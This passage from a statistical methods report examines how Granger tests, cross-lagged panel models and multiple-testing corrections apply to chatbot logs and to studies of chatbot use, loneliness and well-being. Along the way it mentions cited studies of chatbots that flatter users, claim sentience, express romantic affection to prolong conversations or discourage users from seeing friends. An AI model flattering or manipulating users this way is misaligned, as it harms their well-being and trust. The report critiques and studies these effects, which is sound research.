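The experiment with real people also allows a better comparison than the lagged regression. Each participant wrote one opening message and got four different replies to it, so all four replies follow the same history, which addresses Fresh and Shin's objection. An analyst could test whether people write a more flattering second message to the chatbot that flattered them most. The person's mood when writing the opening message is the same for all four, so it can't explain a difference. The comparison would still be imperfect because the replies also differ in length and what people read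 in one panel may affect what they type in another.

Kirk and colleagues report a coarser test, which found no significant difference in users' flattery or relationship-seeking between the four chatbots. This rules out a large effect within these conversations, but not one as small as the coefficients suggest. The special training raised the chatbots' flattery by 0.50 of a point. If each point adds 0.057 of a point to the flattery in the user's next message, that increase would add about 0.03 of a point.

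### A detector that relies on lopsided influence

In *ChatbotID*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Granger tests to tell whether one side of a conversation is a chatbot. They ran the standard pair of regressions, with up to five lags, on features such as tone. In 200 everyday dialogues between two people, the average p-values for tone were .04 in one direction and .01 in the other. When a chatbot took one side, the averages were .03 from user to chatbot and .45 from chatbot to user.

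Yi and colleagues turned each test result into a yes or no and trained a language model to predict these answers while it learned to spot chatbots. The finished detector was right 82–87% of the time on four collections of dialogues. In a separate comparison, a version trained only to classify dialogues scored 63–69%, and adding the Granger results raised this to 71–80%, so the results evidently help identify who is talking.

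The users in these dialogues never read the chatbot's replies. Yi and colleagues took conversations between two people, kept one person's lines unchanged, and had a language model rewrite the other's. The chatbot could respond to the user, but the user's next line was already fixed. This design made the influence lopsided, so the .45 is no evidence that real chatbots don't affect their users.

Yi and colleagues argue that the pattern is genuine because their detector was also 79% accurate on WildChat, where users did read the replies. But WildChat contains only conversations with chatbots, so a detector that always answered "chatbot" would score 100%. The detector also uses the text itself, so its accuracy doesn't show which clue it relied on. Kirk and colleagues' data from real users are better evidence that the influence is lopsided. The users' influence on the chatbot's flattery was more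 than twice the chatbot's influence on theirs, but the smaller coefficient was not zero.

The rewritten dialogues are more useful as a placebo test, because the true effect of the replies on the user is zero. P-values average .5 when there is no relation, and the average here was close to that, at .45, so the chatbot's mirroring did not create much false evidence of influence. This is mildly encouraging, but the dialogues were short. In the original hidden-mood example, a log of 20 messages would give an F of only about 2.5 and a p-value of about .13, so the test could easily miss a false influence in a short log.

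Analysts could use the same method on real logs. For each reply the user read, they could have the same chatbot write a second reply from the same input, which the user never saw. Both replies carry the same information about the conversation so far. If the unread replies predict the user's next message as well as the real ones do, the real replies' predictive power doesn't come from the user reading them. Like the earlier check that averages many answers to one input, this test requires the exact model and its instructions.

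### From minutes to months

Some conversations are too short for the test. With five lags, the full regression has eleven coefficients and loses the first five time steps, so computing F requires at least 17 exchanges. Yi and colleagues' detector was right only 60–61% of the time on dialogues of one to five turns, compared with 87–89% on those with more than 15. Heffner and colleagues' conversations averaged 3.8 pairs of messages, and they could estimate their model only by pooling data from many people.

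Pooling makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make any conversation longer. If Heffner and colleagues' coefficients are true effects and the chatbot answers the user's latest message, one reply that is a point more positive raises the positivity of the user's next message by 0.35 points, the one after by 0.18 and the third by 0.08. By the ninth message, the effect is less than 0.001 points. Under the statistical model, a person who talked to this chatbot every day for six months would finish with the same usual tone as at the start.

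That follows from the equations and is not a finding about people. Mixed-effects regressions like these give each person a usual level and describe short departures from it. Neither model allows that usual level to change, as it would for someone who grows lonelier or more dependent between January and June. Heffner and colleagues leave open whether the gain in happiness lasts, and Kirk and colleagues say that their experiment does not measure long-term consequences. Trials that assign people to a flattering chatbot for weeks can test for such a change directly. A lagged model needs repeated measurements of the same people over a similar period to detect it.

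## Tests across weeks and months of use

Most of the long-term evidence on chatbots and loneliness comes from panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves. A panel typically has only a few waves but hundreds or thousands of people, so analysts fit one pair of equations to everyone's answers.

### One pair of equations for everyone

Let $L_{i,t}$ be the loneliness of person $i$ at wave $t$, and let $U_{i,t}$ be how much that person uses a chatbot. The cross-lagged panel model is

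$$L_{i,t} = a + b\,L_{i,t-1} + c\,U_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t},$$
$$U_{i,t} = a' + b'\,U_{i,t-1} + c'\,L_{i,t-1} + e'_{i,t}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is the cross-lagged effect of use on later loneliness, and $c'$ is the cross-lagged effect of loneliness on later use. Four waves contain three pairs of consecutive waves, so 1,000 people supply 3,000 rows for each equation. The model fits the same coefficients to everyone, so $c$ will be about zero if a chatbot makes half of its users lonelier and the other half less lonely by the same amount.

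Researchers usually report these coefficients in standard deviations. If $c$ is 0.1, someone whose use is one standard deviation above average should be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier at the next wave than an equally lonely person with average use.

### Lonely people who use chatbots more

Chatbot use can predict a rise in loneliness that it didn't cause, even when a user is compared with an equally lonely person. Suppose Ann and Beth both score 5 out of 10 for loneliness in January, and Ann talks to a chatbot every day while Beth never does. If lonely people tend to use chatbots more, Ann is probably lonelier than 5 in most months and was having a good January. By May, without any effect from the chatbot, she is back at 7, while Beth is still at about 5.

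In a numerical example of this, each person has a fixed usual level of loneliness and a fixed usual level of chatbot use. Across people, each usual level has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. At each wave, both scores depart from their usual levels by random amounts with a variance of 1. These departures are independent of each other and don't carry over to the next wave.

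Each score then has a variance of 2. The covariance between loneliness at one wave and the next is 1, and the covariance between loneliness and use is 0.3, whichever waves they come from. The best weights for predicting loneliness solve

$$2b + 0.3c = 1, \qquad 0.3b + 2c = 0.3,$$

which gives $b = 0.49$ and $c = 0.08$. With 1,000 people and a single step between waves, F is about 7.7 and the p-value is about .006. The equation for use gives the same false coefficient of 0.08. An analyst would report that loneliness and chatbot use feed each other, when neither has any influence on the other.

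This is the hidden-mood problem again, except that the hidden cause is a permanent trait, which an analyst with enough waves can separate out.

### Separating a person's usual level from changes

The psychologists Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a way to do this in 2015, in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model*. Their random-intercept model splits every score into three parts:

$$L_{i,t} = m_t + \kappa_i + l_{i,t}, \qquad U_{i,t} = n_t + \omega_i + u_{i,t}.$$

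Here $m_t$ and $n_t$ are the averages for everyone at that wave. The random intercepts $\kappa_i$ and $\omega_i$ are the person's lasting differences from those averages, and they may be correlated. What remains, $l_{i,t}$ and $u_{i,t}$, is how far the person is from their own usual level. The lagged equations use only these remainders:

$$l_{i,t} = b\,l_{i,t-1} + c\,u_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t},$$
$$u_{i,t} = b'\,u_{i,t-1} + c'\,l_{i,t-1} + e'_{i,t}.$$

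The coefficient $c$ now measures whether people were lonelier than their own average after a period in which they used a chatbot more than their own average.

We can't observe a person's usual level directly, but lasting differences between people can produce correlations that persist over time. In the example, loneliness and use have a correlation of 0.15 whether people report them on the same day or a year apart. A correlation that came only from temporary changes would weaken as the time between reports grew. The random-intercept model attributes the part that doesn't weaken to $\kappa$ and $\omega$, so with enough people it would estimate both cross-lagged effects as zero.

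The analyst needs at least three waves of data to see whether a correlation fades. With two measures, two waves give 10 variances and covariances, which are too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. Three waves give 21 for 20 unknowns, which is barely enough, and in practice the software sometimes fails to find a stable solution.

The random-intercept model doesn't control for hidden causes that change over time, such as a divorce that makes someone lonelier and more talkative for a few months.

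Removing each person's stable level of loneliness, $\kappa_i$, can also discard a real effect. If two years of heavy chatbot use before the first survey left someone permanently lonelier, that added loneliness is part of $\kappa_i$, and the test excludes it. A null result therefore means only that temporary changes in use didn't predict later changes in loneliness.

### The bias from few waves

Another way to remove lasting differences between people is to give each person a separate constant, called a fixed effect. This is equivalent to subtracting a person's average from each of their scores. It needs no assumptions about how usual levels vary across people, but it works badly when there are few waves. Someone's average over four surveys is a poor estimate of their usual level, and it includes the scores that the model is meant to predict.

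The economist Stephen Nickell worked out the consequences in 1981. If $b$ is the true share of a departure that carries over to the next wave, and $T$ is the number of steps between waves, the error in the estimate of $b$ is approximately

$$-\frac{1+b}{T-1}.$$

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) used fixed effects to analyze 24 students who each talked to a voice chatbot in ten daily sessions. Ten sessions give only nine steps from one session to the next, so if the true carry-over were 0.5, the estimate would be too low by about 1.5/8, or 0.19, giving 0.31. The researchers considered 24 people too few for a random-intercept model. They repeated their analysis after subtracting each person's mean from their ratings, but this has the same bias.

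The bias is much larger with four surveys, which provide only three steps. The approximation gives −0.75, but it is crude for so few steps. Nickell's exact formula gives −0.54, so a true carry-over of 0.5 would appear as −0.04, as if loneliness at one survey were unrelated to loneliness at the next. Adding people doesn't reduce the bias, because each extra person's average is estimated just as poorly.

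The bias can also distort the estimated effect of use on later loneliness. Suppose people turn to a chatbot when they are lonely, so that each extra point of loneliness adds half a point of use at the next survey. Use otherwise varies at random and has no influence on loneliness. Half of any extra loneliness carries over to the next survey. If use and loneliness vary equally within a person, a fixed-effects regression on four surveys gives a coefficient of about −0.08 from use to later loneliness, so the chatbot appears to comfort people. This happens because a lonely month raises the person's own average, which makes later months look better by comparison. The lonely month also leads to extra use, so the apparent improvement is wrongly attributed to that use.

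The random-intercept model avoids this bias because it estimates how much usual levels vary across the whole sample instead of computing each person's average from a few answers. The plain cross-lagged model also avoids it, but doesn't remove lasting differences between people. An analyst who ran both the plain and fixed-effects versions on four waves could therefore find that chatbots appear to increase loneliness in one and reduce it in the other, even if chatbots had no effect.

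### A year of surveys in four countries

The best-known panel study is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), which had four waves over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults completed at least one survey, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Only 979 completed all four, and another 466 completed three.

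At each wave, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months. These included companionship and regular social conversation, but also advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% reported any social use at a given wave. The average frequency of use stayed about the same over the year, so the test depends on individuals whose use rose or fell.

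Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, greater isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

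In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described the effects on isolation as small and similar in size in both directions. He thinks they suggest a negative feedback loop but advises against calling it a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The surveys asked about some of these changes, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. Breakups predicted a later loss of social connection but no increase in chatbot use, so they are an unlikely explanation. The surveys didn't ask about many other changes, such as illness or a falling-out with a friend.

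In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use predicts isolation but not a loss of connection because social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which use wouldn't be expected to reshape within months. This is plausible, but the plain model can produce the same pattern even when the chatbot has no influence.

In the earlier example, lasting differences between people made up half of the variation in the loneliness score, which is reasonable for a single question. This version uses a broader scale, on which lasting differences make up 83% of the variation, and keeps everything else the same. The false coefficients for 1,000 people and one step, in standard deviations, are as follows.

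| Measure of loneliness | From use to later loneliness | From loneliness to later use |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 0.08 (p ≈ .006) | 0.08 (p ≈ .006) |
| Broader scale | 0.03 (p ≈ .06) | 0.10 (p ≈ .0003) |

With the single loneliness question, the estimated effects between loneliness and chatbot use are small and equal in both directions. With the broader scale, only the effect of loneliness on use is significant. These results match what Folk and Dunn found, even though every true effect here is zero. The broader scale measures people's usual loneliness more accurately, so their chatbot use adds less to a forecast of it. The same accuracy makes the scale better at predicting who generally uses chatbots.

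Lasting differences between people could explain the study's result only if its analysis didn't separate each person's usual levels from changes over time. Summaries of the study describe increases in use and isolation. A random-intercept model, which makes this separation, would justify that wording, but researchers often use the same wording for plain cross-lagged results. Even with random intercepts, a difficult period of several months could explain the result, for the same reason as in the hidden-mood example.

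The difference between the two measures is also weak evidence because one coefficient being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. A direct test of the difference could easily find the data compatible with a small effect on both measures, or no effect on either. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. The finding that lonelier people later use chatbots more is better supported, since it appeared on both measures, though the table shows that the plain model can produce that result falsely too.

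### Companion users, Japanese adults and Chinese students

Three other panels ask similar questions, and their results don't line up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves. For each measure $X$, their equation for well-being $W$ was essentially

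$$W_2 = a + b\,W_1 + c\,X_1 + d\,X_2 + \text{controls},$$

where the subscripts are the two waves. The controls were age, gender, relationship status, how long people had used the service and a correction for who returned.

None of the three measures of earlier engagement had a significant direct link to later well-being. For intensity, the coefficient was −0.03 (p = .51). Zhang and colleagues' main finding is an indirect association. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, when intensive use was associated with lower well-being. This indirect association was also −0.03 (p = .025).

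A Granger test uses only past values, so it would leave out $X_2$ and test the total of the two, about −0.06. The significant half relies on $d$, which links use and well-being reported in the same survey. People whose lives got much worse in month ten, and who then turned to Character.AI for comfort, would make $d$ negative even if the chatbot did no harm. This evidence is therefore weaker than the claim in the study's subtitle that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being.

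The same problem affects the proposed explanation that chatbots displace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues measured that time only in the second survey. Heavier users reported less of it, but that may already have been true a year earlier. Two waves are also too few to estimate random intercepts, and people who had used the chatbots intensively or reported higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. The correction adjusts for these differences as far as the baseline answers capture them.

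*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a 2025 study of 3,533 Japanese adults, measured several uses of ChatGPT separately over six months, including conversation, advice, translation and programming. It used a latent change model, which estimates how much each person changed and relates those changes across variables. When the researchers compared people at one time, those who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and their loneliness was linked to lower well-being. The researchers did not find this indirect link between use and well-being when they analyzed changes over time.

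The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. Lasting differences between people would give the same result, since lonelier people could use ChatGPT more for advice without becoming lonelier. Well-being declined over time only among people who used ChatGPT for programming, and loneliness didn't account for the decline, which fits poorly with the idea that harm comes from treating a chatbot as company.

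Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found a link in the opposite direction from Folk and Dunn's. The study followed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges through three waves, eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third, with a coefficient of −0.166, or about 0.9 of a point on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. Between the first two waves, the coefficient was −0.043 and not significant.

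Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more social anxiety at the next wave, with a coefficient of about 0.16 in both intervals, and anxiety in turn predicted more loneliness. The apparent benefit was mainly among students who had plenty of support from family and friends. For those with little, the coefficient was close to zero (−0.023).

Hu controlled for more than the other researchers did, including depression, social anxiety and students' support from other people at the start. With only demographic controls, the coefficient from chatbot support to loneliness was −0.089, about half the final figure. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average scores at the second and third waves were almost identical, at 12.39 and 12.45, with similar spreads, but the share of students above the usual screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

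Hu tried a random-intercept model, but it did not converge. The reported coefficients therefore come from a plain cross-lagged model and may partly reflect lasting differences between students. For example, cheerful students may rate everything as more supportive, including chatbots. Hu recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so the p-values are probably too small.

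| Study | Waves | Measure of chatbot use | Controls besides the earlier outcome | Result over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Four in 12 months | Frequency of social use | Major life events | More isolation on one question, no significant loss of social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two, a year apart | Intensity, companionship, self-disclosure | Age, gender, relationship status, length of use, chance of returning | No significant direct link to well-being |
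| Japanese adults | Over six months | Several purposes of ChatGPT use | Starting levels, through a model of change | No link through loneliness, lower well-being with programming |
| Hu | Three, eight weeks apart | Feeling supported by chatbots | Demographics, depression, social anxiety, support from people | Less loneliness in one interval of two, more social anxiety in both |

The sharpest disagreement, between Hu's results and Folk and Dunn's, may be smaller than it looks, because Hu measured how supported people felt by a chatbot and Folk and Dunn measured how often people used one. Someone can talk to a chatbot every night and not feel supported by it, and a student who feels well supported may have used it twice. So in the same population, chatbot conversations that people find helpful could precede less loneliness, as Hu found, while more frequent use precedes more, as Folk and Dunn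 found.

In a randomised experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two weeks without AI assistants made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely. This gives some support to the direction of effect that Folk and Dunn reported, although most of the experiment's participants wanted help with work and other practical tasks. The panel studies alone don't establish whether chatbot use makes people more or less lonely.

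### What company records could add

All four panels rely on people's own reports of their chatbot use, which are often inaccurate. Lonely people may also remember their use differently from others. Research on video games has used a better measure, publishers' records of when people played. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined records shared by seven publishers with three surveys of the same players over six weeks. The games ranged from *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* to the shooter *Apex Legends*, and 38,935 players took part.

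Vuorre and colleagues used a random-intercept model to test whether players felt worse after playing more than they usually did. They found little to no evidence that playing time affected well-being or that well-being affected playing time. They estimated that an average player would need to play about ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference. Players' reasons for playing were more closely related to how they felt than playing time was. Those who played because they wanted to tended to feel better than those who felt they had to.

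The null result among players is informative because the sample is large. In a simple regression over one interval, an analyst needs about 8,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a standardised coefficient of 0.03. The panels used by Hu and by Folk and Dunn are much smaller, so they could easily miss effects of the size that Zhang and colleagues estimated. But an average effect close to zero is still compatible with serious harm to a few people. The players were also volunteers, and six weeks is too short to show what years of play might do.

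Chatbot companies could support a similar study, since OpenAI has already linked survey answers to usage records. An outside team would need the company to invite a random sample of users, including light users, and to share each consenting person's daily minutes and messages for several months. The team would also need summary figures on the people who declined or quit, to check whether the volunteers were unusual.

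Time spent is a cruder measure for chatbots than for games, because an hour of help with spreadsheets and an hour of flattery count the same. The company would therefore have to add daily scores for what the chatbot said, such as how often it agreed with the user or discouraged them from seeing friends. It could compute these scores on its own computers, so that no conversation left the company, as long as outsiders could check the labels against a sample of consenting users' messages. The company should also record which model answered each day and whether its memory was on. Researchers would still have to ask participants about their use of other chatbots, which one company's records don't cover.

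## False positives when logs hold many variables

Records shared by a chatbot company would contain far more than two time series. Suppose researchers score 40 features of the replies, such as warmth, length and flattery, and follow 25 outcomes in users, such as loneliness, sleep and time spent with friends. Testing every feature against every outcome takes 1,000 Granger tests. If no feature predicts any outcome, about 50 of these tests will still come out positive at the 5% level.

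The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 1,000 tests here, the threshold becomes 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. But in a 120-day log with two lags, F must then reach 10.8 instead of 3.1, so the F of 4.7 in this report's opening example would no longer be significant. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the researchers would need about three times as much data.

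The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It is designed to keep the share of false positives among the reported findings to 5% on average. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of its rank times 0.00005. The analyst then finds the largest p-value below its limit and reports that test and every test with a smaller p-value. In this invented list, 80 of the 1,000 tests pass at the 5% level.

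| Rank | p-value | Limit for that rank | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00025 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | No | Yes |
| 13 | 0.0011 | 0.00065 | No | No |
| 80 | 0.049 | 0.004 | No | No |

If the twelfth p-value is the last one below its limit, the correction cuts the list from 80 findings to 12, while Bonferroni cuts it to four. About 30 of the 80 were probably real relations, so both corrections discard real findings as well as false ones.

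Features of replies also overlap. Warmth, praise and agreement may be nearly the same thing, so one fluke can appear as three results that seem to confirm each other. Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests are related, but the usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence.

Neither correction protects against false positives from hidden common causes. The false result in the hidden-mood example had a p-value of one in four million, so it would easily remain significant after either correction.

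### Tests that nobody counts

The figure of 1,000 counts one test per pair. But an analyst may try one to five lags, use turns, days and weeks as time steps, and look at four groups of users separately, which makes 60 versions of each test. These versions reuse the same data, so suppose they are equivalent to ten independent tests. An unrelated pair then has a 40% chance of passing at the 5% level in at least one version, so about 400 of 1,000 unrelated pairs would pass. A Bonferroni threshold set for 1,000 tests would produce at least one false positive about 39% of the time, instead of 5%.

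An analyst can try several specifications and report only one without meaning to cheat. If two lags find nothing, three may look sensible, and the analyst reports only the version with three. Writing down the lags, time steps and subgroups before looking at the data prevents this. The analyst can also explore freely in half of the users, then test each surviving pair of variables once in the other half. If 12 pairs survive, the Bonferroni threshold in the second half is a manageable 0.004. The split has to be between users, because messages from the same person resemble each other and a fluke in one half of that person's log may recur in the other.

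### Too few controls or too many

With 65 series available, the analyst also has to choose which to include in each regression. A test that uses only one reply feature and one outcome leaves out 63 recorded series, any of which could be a common cause of the two. But a regression with two lags of every series has 131 coefficients, too many to estimate from a 120-day log. A 140-day log is barely long enough. Its first two days lack complete lagged values, which leaves 138 usable days and only seven degrees of freedom. Each coefficient is then more than four times as uncertain as it would be with only a few controls, even if the predictors are unrelated to one another.

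Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2020), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, show both failures in data on 30 large American stocks. They tested whether the volatility of each stock's price Granger-causes the volatility of each other stock's price, which gives 870 possible links, each tested at the 1% level. Their method, post-double-selection, chooses the controls for each test from all the series.

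| Method | Links found in 2,236 days | Links found in 284 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two stocks at a time | 803 | 85 |
| All 30 stocks in an ordinary regression | 44 | 5 |
| Post-double-selection | 54 | 91 |

Over the long period, the two-stock tests showed almost every stock Granger-causing almost every other. An ordinary regression that included all 30 stocks removed most of those links, leaving 44. Post-double-selection found 54 links, including 43 of those 44. Over the short period, the ordinary regression had too little data to estimate its coefficients reliably and found almost no links. The two-stock tests and post-double-selection found similar numbers of links, but only 14 were the same.

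Nobody knows the true links between these stocks, so the table can't show which method is right. Hecq and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, because they wanted a general picture instead of an exact list. At the 1% level, up to about nine of the 870 tests would be significant by chance.

### Selecting the controls twice

Post-double-selection relies on the lasso, a form of regression that charges a price for every coefficient. It picks the weights $b_j$ that minimise

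$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|,$$

where $e_t$ is the prediction error at time $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the price. A predictor that improves the forecast too little to cover its price gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. To test whether warm replies Granger-cause loneliness, with two lags and 65 series, the analyst would take the following steps.

1. Select predictors of the outcome. A lasso predicts loneliness from the last two values of every series except warmth, including loneliness itself. Suppose it keeps nine of these 128 predictors.
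2. Select predictors of the suspected cause. Two more lassos predict each of the two lagged values of warmth from the same 128 predictors. Suppose they keep eight and seven.
3. Combine the lists. The analyst keeps every predictor that any of the three lassos selected, perhaps 16 after removing duplicates.
4. Test. An ordinary regression predicts loneliness from the 16 controls, and another adds the two lags of warmth. With the small-sample correction that Hecq and colleagues use, the result is the familiar F statistic, but the full regression now has 19 coefficients instead of 131.

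Step 2 can prevent a false positive by keeping a control that doesn't seem to help predict loneliness. Suppose, for example, that long messages from a user weakly predict agitation the next day, with a coefficient of 0.2, and that the length of the chatbot's replies has no effect. Long messages get long replies, so the two lengths have a correlation of 0.9. The log covers 200 days, all series have a standard deviation of about 1, and yesterday's agitation doesn't predict today's.

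An analyst who selects only once keeps reply length in the regression and uses the lasso to choose whether to add message length. The two are so strongly correlated that adding message length improves the prediction little. If the analyst sets the lasso's penalty by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between models, the lasso drops message length in about 86% of such logs. The coefficient on reply length then includes what message length predicts, so it is about 0.18 instead of zero and is significant at the 5% level about 72% of the time. The final regression looks well specified, but its p-value doesn't account for the discarded control.

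Step 2 prevents this because message length predicts reply length so well that the lasso keeps it there. Omitting a control distorts the result only if the control is related to both the outcome and the suspected cause, and such a control is left out only if the lasso misses both relations. Relations that the lasso misses are usually weak, and when both are weak, omitting the control distorts the result little. If the correlation between message length and reply length were 0.2 instead of 0.9, leaving out message length would raise the false positive rate from 5% to only about 9%.

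In simulations with 10 to 100 series and 50 to 500 time steps, post-double-selection had a false positive rate between about 4% and 7% when the random shocks to the series were independent and BIC set the penalty for including predictors. The two-series test had a false positive rate of up to 45%, which rose with the number of time steps. Post-double-selection assumes that only a few predictors matter, but it still performed fairly well when every series had some influence on every other.

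It often misses real effects in short logs. With 100 series and 50 time steps, it detected a true coefficient of 0.2 only 20% of the time, compared with 85% for 200 time steps. A null result from two months of daily data would therefore be very weak evidence of no effect.

The method can only choose among recorded variables. When Hecq and colleagues added 435 series describing how the stocks moved together, the number of links rose from 54 to 113, and only 31 of the original links remained. Adding variables can therefore introduce new links as well as remove old ones. Hecq and colleagues decline to interpret their links as truly causal, and a user's unrecorded mood would mislead this method just as it misleads the two-series test.

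### Other ways to shrink the problem

*Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Identification of Granger Causality via the LASSO* (Das and Babadi, 2021) instead uses the lasso to fit both the restricted and the full regression, then compares their prediction errors, as an F test does. Its theory bounds the chance of a false positive for a log of limited length, whereas the usual F test relies on approximations that need long series. The theory covers only two series with many lags, so it is useful for an analyst who suspects that a reply matters weeks later, but it doesn't extend to controlling for 63 other variables.

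Aslan and Ombao (2024), in *Granger Causality in High-Dimensional Networks of Time Series*, compress the other variables into a few components instead of selecting among them. They subtract whatever these components predict from the two series of interest, then run an ordinary Granger test on what is left. In simulated brain recordings with 512 channels, accuracy was above 0.90 when the other variables had little influence but fell to about 0.64 when their influence was strong, which is when the analyst most needs the correction.

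The standard way to compute compressed components averages over later values as well as earlier ones, so Tuesday's component can contain information from Wednesday. A Granger test has to predict from past data alone, and Aslan and Ombao say that the analyst must use a version of the components based only on the past. Post-double-selection seems the better choice for a question about one reply feature and one outcome, because it keeps named controls that a reader can inspect.

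### How much 180,921 messages are worth

The statistical confidence of all these tests depends on the number of observations, but messages from the same person are not independent. Someone who writes about a prophecy at noon will probably write about it again five minutes later. The study of delusional conversations by Mehta and colleagues has 180,921 user messages from 19 people.

Suppose we want to estimate the average share of user messages that endorse a delusion, and that any two messages from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. With $m$ messages from each person and a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent messages that would give the same precision is

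$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the 19 people contributed equally, $m$ is about 9,522 and the denominator is about 477, so the 180,921 messages carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Collecting more messages from the same people would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches $19/0.05 = 380$ as $m$ grows. One message from each of 400 strangers would give a larger effective sample than a million messages from these 19 people.

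The donors' unequal contributions make the problem worse. One accounts for 31% of all messages in the collection and another for 17%. If user messages are divided in the same way, the 180,921 user messages carry only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The share labelled delusional was 15.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points if every message is treated as independent, but about 6 points if there are effectively only 130.

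Shrinking the study's chi-square of 2,988 by the same factor would be wrong, because the person-specific coefficients in its model already allow for lasting differences between people. Those coefficients also make the precision of each pathway's average strength depend mainly on the number of people. The chatbot-to-user strength averaged 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people, so with 19 people the margin of error is at least 0.3 either way. That margin is much wider than the message count suggests, but the whole range is still well above zero.

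Person-specific coefficients can't account for changes within a person, such as a sleepless week that makes hundreds of consecutive messages alike. They also don't make the 19 donors typical of other users. Refitting the model 19 times, leaving out one person each time, would show whether the result depends on any one donor. If it depends on the donor who supplied 31% of the messages, it is close to a case study of that person.

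### Romantic messages and long conversations

Moore and colleagues provide an example with many labels. For each of their 28 codes, they tested whether a message with that code predicts how much longer the conversation goes on. The equation was

$$\ln(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{code} + \beta_2\,\text{fraction completed} + \varepsilon,$$

where "code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not, and "fraction completed" is how far through the conversation the message comes. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations ran more than twice as long as after messages without it. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient also went with longer conversations.

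With 28 codes, one or two would pass at the 5% level by chance, and the published chart shows only the seven with the largest positive estimates. Estimates picked for their size tend to be too large. Chance is unlikely to explain a doubling, though, and the bigger problem is the control for the fraction of the conversation completed, which nobody knows until the conversation has ended. The number of messages remaining equals the total length times the fraction still to come, so comparing messages at the same fraction is almost the same as comparing the total lengths of their conversations.

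If a conversation of 400 messages has a romantic message at its midpoint, 200 messages follow it, compared with 20 after the midpoint of a 40-message conversation. This difference raises the regression's estimate of the effect of romance. But 200 messages also came before the romantic one. If people and chatbots express affection only after a few hundred messages, and this has no influence on when they stop, romance will still predict long conversations in the regression, because the analysis discards the time order that a Granger test is meant to use.

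Differences between people are another explanation. Among donors who supplied dozens of conversations or more, the typical conversation ranged from 6 messages to 196. The equation has no person-specific coefficients, so if the donors with long conversations are also the romantic ones, $\beta_1$ will be positive even if romance never prolongs a conversation. Moore and colleagues adjusted their error bars for the grouping of messages by person. The adjustment widens the error bars without changing the estimate, and it is unreliable with 19 groups of such unequal size.

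The activity itself may also explain the length. Some donors engaged in extended erotic role-play, which produces both romantic messages and long conversations. Romantic messages from the user predict a doubling in length, just as those from the chatbot do. We would expect this if both reflect the type of conversation, but a chatbot that draws people in with affection could produce the same result.

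Human judges often disagreed with the labelling model about some of the other codes in the chart, which is a more basic problem. In the check, they accepted only 4 of the 13 messages flagged as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 5 of the 14 flagged as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities. They accepted far more of the romance labels, 11 of 12 for the chatbot and 9 of 12 for users.

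Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it, which is fair. In their conclusion, they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which the regression can't support. A better test, which they already have the data for, would compare conversations that have all reached, say, message 50, to see whether those with a romantic message at that point are less likely to end soon. It would control for the person and the earlier messages, all of which are known at message 50.

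### Conclusions that depend on the labelling model

Labelling choices add another set of uncounted tests. An analyst might try three labelling models, four prompt wordings and three cutoffs for a yes, and so have 36 versions of every series before running any regression.
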